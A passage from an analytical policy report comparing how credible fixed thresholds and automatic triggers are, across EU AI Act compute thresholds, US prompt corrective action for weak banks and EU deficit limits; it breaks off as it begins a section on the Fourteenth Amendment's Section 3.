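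In theory this kind of rule was credible, because it applied before anyone depended on the chips. But a rule is less credible if a later government can easily cancel it, and a new administration could cancel both the order and the caps without a vote in Congress. The Parliament and the Council would have to change the law to remove the EU threshold altogether. The American reversals are weak evidence about the thresholds themselves, since one new president with different priorities made both.

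The caps would also have done little to limit concentration among companies. They restricted where chips could go, so a US company could double its computing power and still comply as long as it kept the same proportions abroad. The general authorisation would have been most useful to the largest cloud companies, so the rule might have strengthened them against foreign rivals.

### How a fixed figure goes out of date

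Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about an eighth as many two years later.

For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, soon after the Act became law. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The approximation gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to produce R1, which in January 2025 matched OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, on several tests of mathematics and programming.

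A model can also perform better if it uses more computing power while answering (inference). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that this had brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science, and that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Some of those techniques are further training, which counts towards the EU total when the same company does it. Computing power used for inference does not count, so a model at 9 × 10²⁴ operations stays below the threshold however long it works on each answer.

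Erben and colleagues agree that the link between initial training and capability has weakened, but Bengio and colleagues found that larger training runs still produce better models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* adds that risk depends on more than capability. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in how they are regulated, but the point is sound, because a model's danger also depends on who can use it and for what. The think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the EU for relying on a single number in a law that otherwise regulates AI according to its use.

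Legislators who want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, while those who want to single out the most advanced models should raise it as the largest training runs grow. The Act's definition of high impact capabilities suggests the second aim, and Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By Epoch AI's count, the EU threshold already covered more models than that before the duties began. But raising it to 10²⁶ would put models like R1 even further below it.

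Legislators could instead cover any model trained with at least, say, a tenth of the computation used for the largest one. Such a threshold would rise as training runs grew, but a developer could not be sure in advance whether a model would be covered, because that would depend on rivals' training runs, which companies often keep secret.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the figure is only a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of dangerous capabilities, which several companies use for their own thresholds, measure the danger more directly but can't be run until there is a model to test. CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, a think tank's recommendations to governments, argues that reasonable but imperfect thresholds protect the public better than waiting for certainty, and compares them to the interim limits that experts set in radiology and food safety.

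This reply works well for false alarms, since an unnecessary safety test burdens a developer far less than an unnecessary ban. It works less well for misses, because examining the models above the threshold will not reveal a dangerous one below it. The EU relies on the Commission to designate those models individually, which depends on a small staff and a scientific panel noticing them in time.

### What a training threshold misses about power

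The number of operations used in training is a sign of what a model can do, but not of who controls it or whether anyone can restrain that person or company. A start-up could cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations by renting 10,000 AI chips, less than 0.1% of those in operation at the end of 2025, for a month, while a company that owned half the world's AI chips and rented them all to others would never cross it. The Act also applies the systemic-risk duties to developers who publish their models for anyone to download, although publication spreads control more widely.

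A company or government that wanted power might never release its best model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may cover unreleased models. The Commission considers them covered at least when their internal use is essential to a product or service sold in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. But the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that replaced soldiers with AI systems loyal to one leader could therefore fall outside the Act, however much computing power it used.

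The criteria for designating models below the threshold come closer to measuring power than the threshold does. They include a model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A count of users can reveal that many businesses depend on a model, even if it took little computing power to train. But reaching 10,000 users triggers no duties by itself, because the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model.

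## Prompt corrective action: a mandatory ladder for weak banks

The US Congress has tried to take decisions about weak banks away from officials. Since 1992, banks whose capital falls below set ratios have faced increasingly severe restrictions and, ultimately, closure. This system, called prompt corrective action, is the best-tested example of a response ladder.

### What forbearance cost in the 1980s

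Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money to home buyers at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and they became insolvent. Their regulator let most of them stay open. It also lowered the capital they had to hold from 5% of deposits to 4% in 1980 and 3% in 1982, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Thrifts that the authorities closed or sold between 1980 and 1988 had been insolvent for about 18 months on average.

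Forbearance gave thrifts time to recover, but it also encouraged them to gamble. Suppose a thrift has assets worth $98 million and owes depositors $100 million, so closing it would cost the insurance fund $2 million. If it stays open, its owners can make a bet with a 20% chance of gaining $10 million and an 80% chance of losing $10 million. They have nothing left to lose, and a win would leave them with $8 million. A loss would cost the fund $12 million, so its expected cost rises from $2 million to 0.8 × 12 = $9.6 million. Insured depositors have no reason to stop the bet by withdrawing their money.

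Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. It reports that published estimates had ranged from under $100 billion to $500 billion. Delay may also have hurt the wider economy. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* finds that states with more forbearance had more lending at first but larger falls in credit and output after forbearance ended in 1989.

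Bank supervisors were also reluctant to act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) reports that supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks, and that about half of the cases did not improve. GAO concluded that supervisors could and should have taken stronger action in 37 cases. It proposed a system of tripwires that would force supervisors to act, and in December 1991 Congress passed a law creating one.

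### Five categories of bank

Banks calculate their own capital ratios and report them every quarter, and examiners check the figures. The ratios determine a bank's category. The table uses the limits in force in June 2026, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Capital measures and capital category definitions*. The first three ratios are percentages of risk-weighted assets, while the leverage ratio compares capital with unweighted assets. Tier 1 capital and common equity count only the forms of capital best able to absorb losses.

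| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No dividend that would make the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Also limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | No dividends, limited growth, and a plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days |
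| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Also limits on executive pay, and further measures such as a forced sale of shares or dismissal of managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Receivership, generally within 90 days |

A bank must meet all four ratios to count as well or adequately capitalized, so missing even one puts it in a lower category. In receivership, the FDIC takes over the bank, protects insured depositors and sells what it can.

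A hypothetical bank has $1,000 million of assets ($500 million after risk weighting) and $60 million of capital, all of it common equity. Its leverage ratio is 6%, and it is well capitalized. Loan losses of $15 million reduce its capital to $45 million and its ratio to 4.6%, so it becomes adequately capitalized. It then loses another $10 million. Its ratio falls to 3.6%, and it is undercapitalized. It has to stop paying dividends, get approval to open a branch, and submit a plan for raising capital. Raising a little over $4 million would make it adequately capitalized again.

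If the bank instead loses $10 million more, its ratio falls to 2.6% and its supervisor has to intervene. Another $7 million of losses leaves it with $18 million of capital, or 1.9% of its remaining assets, and the 90 days begin. It has gone from the top category to the bottom one by losing $42 million, about 4% of its original assets.

### What supervisors must do and what they may do

Some restrictions apply without a decision by the supervisor. Under the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title, an undercapitalized bank may not pay dividends, and it generally may not grow until the supervisor has accepted its plan to restore its capital. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to a limit.

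When a bank is significantly undercapitalized, the supervisor has to take at least one measure from a list. The law presumes that it will take three: make the bank raise capital or merge, restrict its dealings with related companies, and limit the interest it pays on deposits. Under this form of comply-or-explain, the supervisor can omit any of the three only if it determines in writing that the measure would not serve the law's purpose, which is to resolve banks' problems at the least long-term cost to the insurance fund.

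Other measures are optional. The supervisor may dismiss managers who were in office well before the trouble began, order the bank to shrink, or make it sell a subsidiary. It may also treat a bank with unsafe practices as if it were one category lower. It can't use this power to classify a bank as critically undercapitalized, so only the tangible equity ratio can start the 90 days.

Even the receivership requirement has an exception, though it becomes harder to use as the delay grows. The supervisor may choose another course if the FDIC agrees and the supervisor documents why it would serve the law's purpose better. That decision lapses after 90 days unless the supervisor makes a new one. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized after roughly nine months to a year, the supervisor must appoint a receiver unless the bank has positive net worth, is following its plan, has sound or improving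 earnings and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of the supervisor and the FDIC must also certify that they do not expect the bank to fail. Requiring two agencies to agree adds no check where the FDIC is the bank's supervisor, as it is for many state banks.

Supervisors still use the ladder. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve issued a directive to Small Business Bank in Kansas, which was significantly undercapitalized. The directive was the third enforcement action against the bank since 2023 (Campbell 2026, *Fed warns that Kansas bank 'significantly undercapitalized'*).

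### What happened after 2007

The financial crisis was the law's first severe test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that fell into the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of the 569, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period. Only 30 had recovered, and the remaining 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the fund.

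Another 25 banks failed without being reported as undercapitalized. They cost the fund a median of 29.1% of their assets, compared with 27.7% for the banks that went through the ladder. After adjusting for the banks' finances, GAO estimated that the ladder reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison doesn't measure the law's overall effect, because the 25 banks were also subject to it and may have held more capital as a result.

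The size of the losses suggests that book capital was overstated. If book capital were accurate, closing the imaginary bank with $18 million of capital left would cost the fund little. A loss of 27.7% would cost it about $265 million. Some of that would come from winding up the bank and selling its loans quickly, but much would come from loans worth far less than the bank's accounts stated.

A comparison with the years before 1991 is difficult because the two crises had different causes. The evidence suggests that the law shortened the delay in closing banks after their reported capital ran out, but did not make banks report their losses sooner. Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, studied 433 banks that the FDIC closed between 2007 and 2014. They estimate that late closure may have accounted for up to $18.5 billion of the FDIC's $49.8 billion in costs. By stricter measures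 that allow for bad loans, these banks' capital had fallen below 2% between 12 and 18 months before they closed. The thrifts of the 1980s stayed open for about 18 months after their ordinary accounts showed they were insolvent.

Banks near a threshold have a reason to report losses late. If the imaginary bank had postponed recognising $5 million of its second loss, it would have reported a leverage ratio of 4.1% and remained adequately capitalized. During the 2007–2009 crisis, US banks that were slower to recognise expected loan losses were less likely to face severe enforcement action or closure. Supervisors may have accepted unclear accounts as an excuse to wait. Thresholds can also improve banks' behaviour. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of them.

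### Silicon Valley Bank and the problem of late signals

Capital falls only when a bank recognises a loss, which may be long after the decisions that caused it. This happened at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds at low interest rates. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year and cost $100 is worth only about $80 once the market rate rises to 4%. US rules let SVB leave such losses out of its capital ratios until it sold the bonds.

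At the end of 2022, SVB had about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its parent company's entire capital. Yet the parent reported a common equity ratio of 12%, above the average for similar banks, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). On 8 March 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold, and customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. SVB had counted as well capitalized until that week, so none of the restrictions for undercapitalized banks applied.

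Federal Reserve examiners raised concerns about SVB's management of liquidity, the cash it could raise quickly, as early as 2018, and in 2021 they found "foundational shortcomings". They downgraded the bank in June 2022 and began work on an enforcement action that summer, but had not finished it when SVB failed. Signature Bank in New York failed two days later. The FDIC had made recommendations about Signature's liquidity in 2018 that were still open, but it took its first enforcement action only the day before the bank failed. The FDIC estimated that the two failures would cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion.

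Supervisors had also been slow to use their discretion before 2008. GAO's 2011 review found that 82.5% of 252 failed banks had been on a supervisor's watch list, typically for more than 600 days. But of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, about 28% had faced no enforcement action outside the ladder until their last 90 days. The share fell to about 8% for later failures.

### Proposals for earlier triggers

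GAO proposes adding triggers based on other warning signs, such as bad loans, fast growth or unstable funding. In its tests, an unusually high level of bad loans (one standard deviation above the average) raised the chance of failure within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. A trigger based on bad loans could justify requiring a plan or a limit on growth, but not receivership, because more than nine in ten banks with that many bad loans would survive the year.

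*Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec 2016) recommends a ratio that takes bad loans into account as an early warning. That ratio would have done little to expose SVB, whose trouble came from bonds. Counting bond losses in capital would have helped, but it would also penalise banks that can hold their bonds until they are repaid in full. FDIC officials raised a related objection, that the next crisis may not have the same warning signs as past ones. They also feared that the public would see explicit triggers as restrictions on lending.

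Congress has twice told regulators to look beyond capital. The 1991 law included standards for management and asset quality, but Congress gave supervisors more flexibility over them in 1994. By 2024 the FDIC had used these standards to escalate a concern only three times since 2018, and the Federal Reserve said it had not used them for this purpose. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 told the Federal Reserve to write rules for early intervention at large bank groups, using measures besides capital. The Federal Reserve proposed rules in 2012 but never completed them, and GAO again urged it to do so in 2024 (Reg Report, *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed*, 2024).

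GAO reported that, as of February 2026, Congress had not acted on GAO's call for new triggers. In August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures for escalating concerns. Credit Slips' *The Financial Regulatory Credibility Problem* (2023) suggests why Congress might hesitate: borrowers who benefit from easy credit have a strong interest in lax rules, while the cost is spread across many people who may never notice it.

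Supervisors are also becoming less free to act early. On 27 August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, finalised rules that direct examiners towards material financial risks, according to Sanneh (2026) in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The agencies want examiners to spend less effort on processes and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Examiners could still treat a serious liquidity shortage as a material risk. But many of the early warnings at SVB concerned its stress tests and planning, and examiners may now find such warnings harder to issue.

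### Where the ladder works

Defenders of the 1991 law reply that Congress mainly wanted to stop supervisors from keeping failed banks open. Supervisors told GAO that the law helps state regulators close banks despite heavy pressure to wait, and that the 90 days give the FDIC time to find buyers and get higher offers. These officials run the system, but their views fit the law's design, which removes the easiest excuses for delay. The ladder has largely ended the open forbearance of the 1980s, when supervisors knowingly let thrifts with no reported capital operate for years. Cole and White's findings concern hidden losses, which do not trigger a deadline based on reported capital.

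The automatic steps work best at the start and end of the process. The ban on dividends and the limits on growth take effect without a supervisor having to confront the bank, and they do little harm if the bank turns out to be sound. Receivership is far more drastic, but by then the owners have little left to lose and further delay mainly puts the insurance fund at risk. In the middle stages, supervisors choose from a list of measures, but many banks pass through too quickly for the choice to matter. Nearly half of the 270 failed banks had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters.

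The threat of closure is credible because most failing banks have much less power than their supervisors. These banks depend on a licence and on deposit insurance, and the FDIC has the money and legal power to replace them, often over a weekend, with little disruption to customers. But some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks were more likely to receive financial help or extra time, and the government did support Citigroup during the crisis. A deadline for closing a company is much less believable when the government fears the closure more than the company does, as it might if hospitals and ministries depended on an AI developer.

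## European deficit limits and the governments that set them aside

The FDIC can close a failing bank over its owners' objections, whereas the European Union's borrowing limits apply to governments whose own finance ministers vote on whether to penalise one another. Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, a member state should keep its annual deficit within 3% of GDP and its debt within 60%. Countries that share a currency have reason to want such limits because heavy borrowing by one can raise costs for all of them. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines and a schedule of sanctions, but no country has ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

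### From a high deficit to a fine

Governments report their own deficits and debts, and Eurostat, which has had stronger powers since Greece misreported its deficit, checks the figures. The European Commission must write a report on any country that fails to meet either limit. The table shows the steps that follow under Article 126 of the treaty (European Union, 2020). The deadlines come from *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (Council of the European Union, 1997), last amended in 2024. "Council" here means the member states' finance ministers.

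| Step | Who acts | Do ministers vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the country | Commission | No |
| Opinion on the report, within two weeks | Committee of senior finance and central bank officials | No |
| Proposal to declare the deficit excessive | Commission | No |
| Decision that the deficit is excessive | Council | Yes |
| Recommendation to correct it, with up to six months to act | Council | Yes |
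| Finding that the country has not taken effective action | Council | Yes |
| Notice to take measures, within two months of that finding | Council, euro countries only | Yes |
| Fine or other sanction, within four months of the notice | Council, euro countries only | Yes |

Ministers vote on five decisions between the report and a fine, but they cannot vote on their own country's case. Each decision needs the support of at least 55% of the other countries entitled to vote, and those supporters must represent at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Ministers can protect a colleague by withholding enough votes to keep a decision below either threshold, which stops the procedure.

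The treaty also allows leniency. A deficit slightly above 3% is not excessive if the excess is exceptional and temporary, and debt above 60% is acceptable if it is falling fast enough. The treaty permits but does not require the Council to act at each of the last three steps. The Commission and other governments cannot sue a country for running an excessive deficit, though they can sue over most other breaches of EU law. US merger law, by contrast, lets parties other than the federal agencies sue.

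### How votes replaced automatic sanctions

Germany originally wanted something much closer to an automatic trigger. *Proposal by Theo Waigel for a Stability Pact for Europe* (Waigel, 1995), by the German finance minister, would have required any country with a deficit above 3% of GDP to deposit 0.25% of its GDP, without interest, for each full or partial percentage point of excess. A deficit of 4.1% would count as two points over the limit and require a deposit of 0.5% of GDP. The country would get its money back once its deficit fell to 3%, but would lose it if the deficit was still too high after two years. A qualified majority of governments could grant exceptions in extreme cases, so penalties would have applied unless ministers voted to stop them.

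Other governments agreed that the treaty's budget rules needed strengthening but would not accept automatic sanctions (Heipertz and Verdun, *The Stability and Growth Pact*, 2005). They objected to losing more control over their own budgets. By January 1996 German officials had also learned that automatic sanctions would contradict the Maastricht Treaty, according to a news report republished by European Sources Online, and nobody wanted to renegotiate the treaty.

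France and Germany also argued about how deep a recession should be to excuse a high deficit. They agreed that a 2% fall in GDP would be enough and that ministers would judge some smaller falls case by case. France wanted ministers to consider falls of 0.5% or more, and Germany wanted the minimum to be 1%. At a summit in Dublin in December 1996, Chancellor Kohl and President Chirac settled on the midpoint, 0.75%, although there was no economic argument for it.

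Germany obtained a legally non-binding resolution instead of automatic sanctions. In it, the heads of government invited the Council to always impose sanctions on a country that failed to correct its deficit. If the Council did not act on a Commission recommendation, it was to explain why in writing and publish each country's vote, a form of comply-or-explain. German leaders presented the outcome as a success, but one German commentator told a reporter that they had given away the basic principle because politicians would still decide on sanctions (The Irish Times' *Luxembourg solution saves the day for the Franco-German axis*).

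### The votes of November 2003

Portugal was the first country to face the procedure, in 2002. In January 2003 the Council decided that Germany's deficit was excessive, and in May the Commission judged that Germany had taken the measures the Council asked for. In June the Council decided that France's deficit was excessive too. It told both countries to bring their deficits below 3% of GDP by 2004, but growth was weak, and by autumn neither was on course.

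The Commission asked the Council to find that France had taken no effective action and that Germany's action was inadequate, and to give both countries notice, the last step before sanctions. Its terms were lenient, giving both countries an extra year, until 2005. In return, it wanted France to cut its deficit, adjusted for the business cycle, by 1% of GDP in 2004, and Germany by 0.8%.

The ministers voted on 25 November. A cable by US diplomats in Frankfurt, published by Scoop as *The EU Stability and Growth Pact*, lists how each country voted. Votes were weighted at the time, from 2 for Luxembourg to 10 for each of the largest countries, and a decision needed two-thirds of the total. On the notice to France, the other eleven euro countries had 60 votes, so the Commission needed 40. It got 30, from Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Austria and Finland.

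Germany and France each had 10 votes, which would have been enough to approve the notice to the other. Portugal, which was still under the procedure itself, also voted against the Commission. If the treaty had barred all three countries from voting on each other's cases, the Commission would have had 30 votes out of 45, exactly two-thirds. Italy opposed the notices too, and diplomats thought it was protecting itself, since its deficit was likely to be close to 3% the following year.

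Ministers then adopted their own conclusions, which held both procedures "in abeyance" and accepted promises from France and Germany to bring their deficits below 3% of GDP by 2005. They asked for adjustments of 0.8% of GDP from France and 0.6% from Germany, in each case only 0.2 points less than the Commission wanted. Belgium and Greece, which had just supported the Commission, joined the majority, and the conclusions passed with 40 votes out of 60.

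Germany objected to the procedure more than to the cuts. Its delegation rejected every draft that mentioned the notice step, because sanctions were the next step. German officials told the diplomats that the Commission was punishing them for a plan it had approved in May. They blamed the worse figures on revised statistics, low inflation and a lower estimate of potential output, the same kind of estimate that misled the Federal Reserve in the 1970s.

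The Commission complained that the Council had given no reasons for rejecting its recommendations, although the 1997 resolution called for them. Pedro Solbes, the commissioner responsible, said that only a rule-based system could ensure equal treatment, while Italy's finance minister called the outcome "perfectly in line" with the pact (RFE/RL (2003)). The European Central Bank's *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* warned of "serious dangers" to the credibility of the euro's institutions, but financial markets did not react. The bank's governors had already said that the Commission's own proposals stretched the rules to the limit.

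### What the Court annulled and what it left alone

The Commission took the Council to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004, *Commission v Council* (Case C-27/04) annulled the parts of the Council's conclusions that suspended the procedures and changed the earlier recommendations. The regulation allowed a suspension only when a country was complying, but the Council had made it depend on promises that France and Germany had written for themselves. The Council also could not change its recommendations unless the Commission first proposed a change. Only euro countries had voted on the conclusions, although all member states should vote on recommendations of that kind.

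The judges did not annul the Council's refusal to act, reasoning that a vote short of the required majority produces no decision to annul. They accepted that a procedure could halt in this way. They declined to say whether the Council could ever have a duty to give notice, but noted that the Commission could sue the Council for failure to act. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, consider the outcome of such a case uncertain because the treaty says only that the Council "may" give notice.

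Ministers could therefore have protected France and Germany lawfully by voting no and adopting no text. *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* (King, 2004) noted that the Council still seemed free to ignore the Commission. The Dutch finance minister, Gerrit Zalm, said the pact was not dead but "in the refrigerator" (DW, *Court Annulls EU Stability Pact Suspension*, 2004).

In December 2004 the Commission decided that neither France nor Germany needed to take further steps for the time being. The following year governments loosened the Stability and Growth Pact by letting any fall in annual GDP excuse a high deficit and by lengthening the deadlines. The original regulation envisaged sanctions within ten months of the figures that revealed the deficit, while the current version allows 16. Germany missed the 2005 target as well, but by 2007 both countries had deficits below 3% of GDP and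 had left the excessive deficit procedure.

### Fines that stand unless ministers reject them

After the euro debt crisis began, governments tried to make fines harder to block. The new rules are in *Sanctions in the Corrective Part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, a chapter of a 2011 regulation. Once the Council finds that a euro country has not taken effective action, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2% of GDP. Under this procedure, known as reverse majority voting, the fine stands unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days.

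Suppose that countries with 60% of the population oppose a fine and countries with 40% support it. The fine fails under ordinary voting, where supporters need 65% to impose it, but stands under reverse voting, where opponents need 65% to block it.

But the reverse vote comes only after ministers have found, in an ordinary vote, that the country failed to act. In 2003 they refused to make that finding. The proposed finding against France received 37 of 77 votes and needed 52, so the 2011 rule would not have applied. The Commission can also recommend reducing or cancelling the fine, because of exceptional economic circumstances or at the country's request.

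Spain and Portugal tested the new rule in 2016. In July the Council found that both would miss their deadlines and that their efforts fell well short of what it had recommended (Council of the European Union's *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016)). That finding obliged the Commission to propose fines, which could have cost Spain about €2 billion. The Commission recommended cancelling them, citing both countries' requests, the difficult economy, their reforms and their promises to comply (European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016)). In August the ministers let this recommendation stand (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016)), although the formal decision on Portugal is titled a decision "on imposing a fine" (Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017)). Reverse voting, which governments had designed to keep ministers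 from blocking fines, in this case protected the Commission's decision to cancel them.

Leniency may have been the right choice, since Portugal's deficit fell to about 2% of GDP that year. But the Commission had also given France repeated extensions. In May 2016, when an interviewer asked why, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker answered, "because it is France". Juncker had helped to broker the pact's Dublin deal as prime minister of Luxembourg.

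In 2015 the EU managed to fine Spain €19 million for false spending figures reported by the region of Valencia. The fine was small, and no other government had an interest in defending false statistics.

### Escape clauses for defence and energy

Governments suspended the normal requirements during the pandemic and reformed them in April 2024. The limits of 3% of GDP for deficits and 60% for debt remain, but each country now agrees a path for its public spending over several years. If its debt is above 60% and its budget is not close to balance, the Commission must write a report when spending departs from the path by more than 0.3% of GDP in a year or 0.6% in total. The amended regulation provides for fines of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until the country acts. These smaller fines are more credible, but no country has yet received one.

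The reformed rules include a national escape clause. With the Council's approval, a country may exceed its path when exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major effect on its public finances. In 2025 the Commission invited governments to use the clause to spend up to an extra 1.5% of GDP a year on defence until 2028. By June 2026, 17 of the 27 member states were using it and Spain was about to join them, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility*.

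That month the Commission proposed extending the clause to energy. The proposal would let countries already using it spend part of the extra room, 0.6% of GDP over 2026 to 2028, on reducing their dependence on fossil fuels. Estonia and Latvia, which had used their full allowance for defence, could exceed it within limits.

The European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission on the rules, objected to the energy proposal. Its chair, Pieter Hasekamp, said that the Board had accepted the defence exception because there was a clear emergency, but that the case for energy was less obvious. He called the proposal a "bad signal" because it implied that the EU could reinterpret its rules whenever a new crisis came. He also worried about adding to spending while inflation was rising. Under governments' own plans, budgets would tighten by 0.5% of EU GDP in 2027, but the Board expected them to loosen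 by 0.2%, and defence explained only a small part of the difference.

Three months earlier the Board had criticised the Commission for being too rigid. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board warns against "mechanical" application of Stability and Growth Pact* reports the Board's complaint that the Commission had sorted the 2026 budget plans into compliance categories without paying enough attention to the wider economy. The two criticisms are compatible, because officials can consider a country's situation when they apply a limit and still refuse to add new exceptions to it. The Commission was doing nearly the opposite, applying the rules by strict arithmetic while being politically flexible about what they covered.

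The excessive deficit procedure is still in use. The Council of the European Union's papers for 2026 include a *Council Decision on the existence of an excessive deficit in Bulgaria*, a country that had adopted the euro only that January.

### Two domestic limits

How well a national deficit limit holds depends on how hard it is to set aside. Since 2009, Germany's constitution has contained a "debt brake" that limits the federal deficit, adjusted for the business cycle, to 0.35% of GDP. Judges enforce it, and in November 2023 the Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund.

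In March 2025 Germany's parliament amended the debt brake to exempt defence spending above 1% of GDP and to allow a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects. The amendment won the required two-thirds majority in both chambers, with more than 500 votes in the lower house, where it needed 489. Its supporters hurried it through the outgoing parliament because parties that might block it had won over a third of the seats in the next one. The Christian Democrats, who had campaigned on keeping the debt brake, had to explain their reversal, and the Greens obtained €100 billion for climate projects in return for their votes. The override was legal but required political sacrifices, much as Lohmann's theory recommends.

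The US Congress can set aside its own deficit rule more easily. Under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, the White House budget office keeps a running total of what new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit. If the total is a net cost at the end of a yearly session, the president must order automatic cuts to a range of programmes, including up to 4% of Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people. No president has ordered these cuts, because Congress has cancelled or postponed them each time. It did so after the tax cuts of 2017 and in November 2025, after that year's large tax and spending law.

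On paper, the American rule is more automatic than anything in the European pact, because no official has to find that anyone misbehaved. But Congress can cancel the cuts with an ordinary law, and its members would have to defend the cuts to voters if they took effect. Both parties usually vote to cancel them, often through one clause in a long budget bill.

### Whether power or poor design explains the record

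Many observers concluded from the Council's 2003 vote that such rules fail because powerful governments judge their own compliance. Collignon (2004), in *The end of the Stability and Growth Pact?*, blames bullying by the two largest member states, which he says had no genuine economic reason for their stance. But he also points out that the vote applied the pact as governments had written it, since requiring a vote allows the Council to overrule the Commission. In his view, the fault lies in trying to coordinate budgets in an incomplete federation.

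Others blame the limits themselves. Suppose a country has a GDP of 1,000, a deficit of 30 (3% of GDP) and taxes equal to 40% of GDP. If a recession reduces GDP by 2%, to 980, tax revenue falls by 8 and the deficit rises to 38, or 3.9% of GDP, even though the government has not changed tax rates or spending. Spending cuts would deepen the recession, and a fine would add to the deficit. Threatening a fine may be useful, but imposing one seldom is. Kydland and Prescott described this problem as time inconsistency.

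Ministers know that their own country may be next, and this explains all these cases more simply than poor design or power does. Poor design explains why ministers were reluctant to impose sanctions in 2003 and 2016, when even the Commission wanted to give the countries more time, but not why Germany and France voted to protect each other or why Juncker gave the answer he did. Power doesn't explain why Spain and Portugal escaped their fines, because neither could dominate other governments. Governments rewrote the pact in 2005, 2011 and 2024, and each time they kept the votes that let them stop a case before it reached a fine.

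The limits may still influence governments that expect no fine, though studies disagree. Afflatet (2017), in *Deficit Policy within the Framework of the Stability and Growth Pact*, found no sign that countries changed their deficit policy after joining the euro or after the breach of 2003, and recommended sanctions that politicians cannot influence. But Caselli and Wingender compared actual deficits with an estimate of what they would have been without the 3% limit, and found that the limit made large deficits rarer and brought more countries close to 3%, though it also made large surpluses rarer.

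The 2003 cable helps explain how a limit can work without fines. German officials said pressure under the pact had persuaded France to cut its deficit for 2004 by a further 0.1% of GDP. Germany's finance minister had used the pact at home to justify cutting subsidies, and this was one reason he resented a formal finding against him.

The limits had their clearest effect before countries joined the euro. Italy reduced its deficit from about 7% of GDP in 1996 to under 3% in 1997, partly with a special tax and other temporary measures, because a higher figure could have kept it out of the euro. The other governments could refuse entry without fining anyone or harming an economy in recession, and until Italy joined, it had no vote to offer them in return for leniency.

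## Whether the US Constitution disqualifies insurrectionists automatically

Like the test for joining the euro, Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts entry. It bars officials who broke their oath to the Constitution by taking part in an insurrection from holding office again. The trigger is conduct, not a number, so no statistical office can report that someone has crossed it, and the amendment does not say who should decide. In 2024 this omission helped determine whether Donald Trump could run for president.

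### Whom the amendment bars

After the Civil War, the Southern states sent former rebels to Congress. They included four Confederate generals and Alexander Stephens, the Confederacy's vice president (Baude and Paulsen, *The Sweep and Force of Section Three*, 2024). Congress responded with Section 3, which the states ratified in 1868 with the rest of the Fourteenth Amendment.

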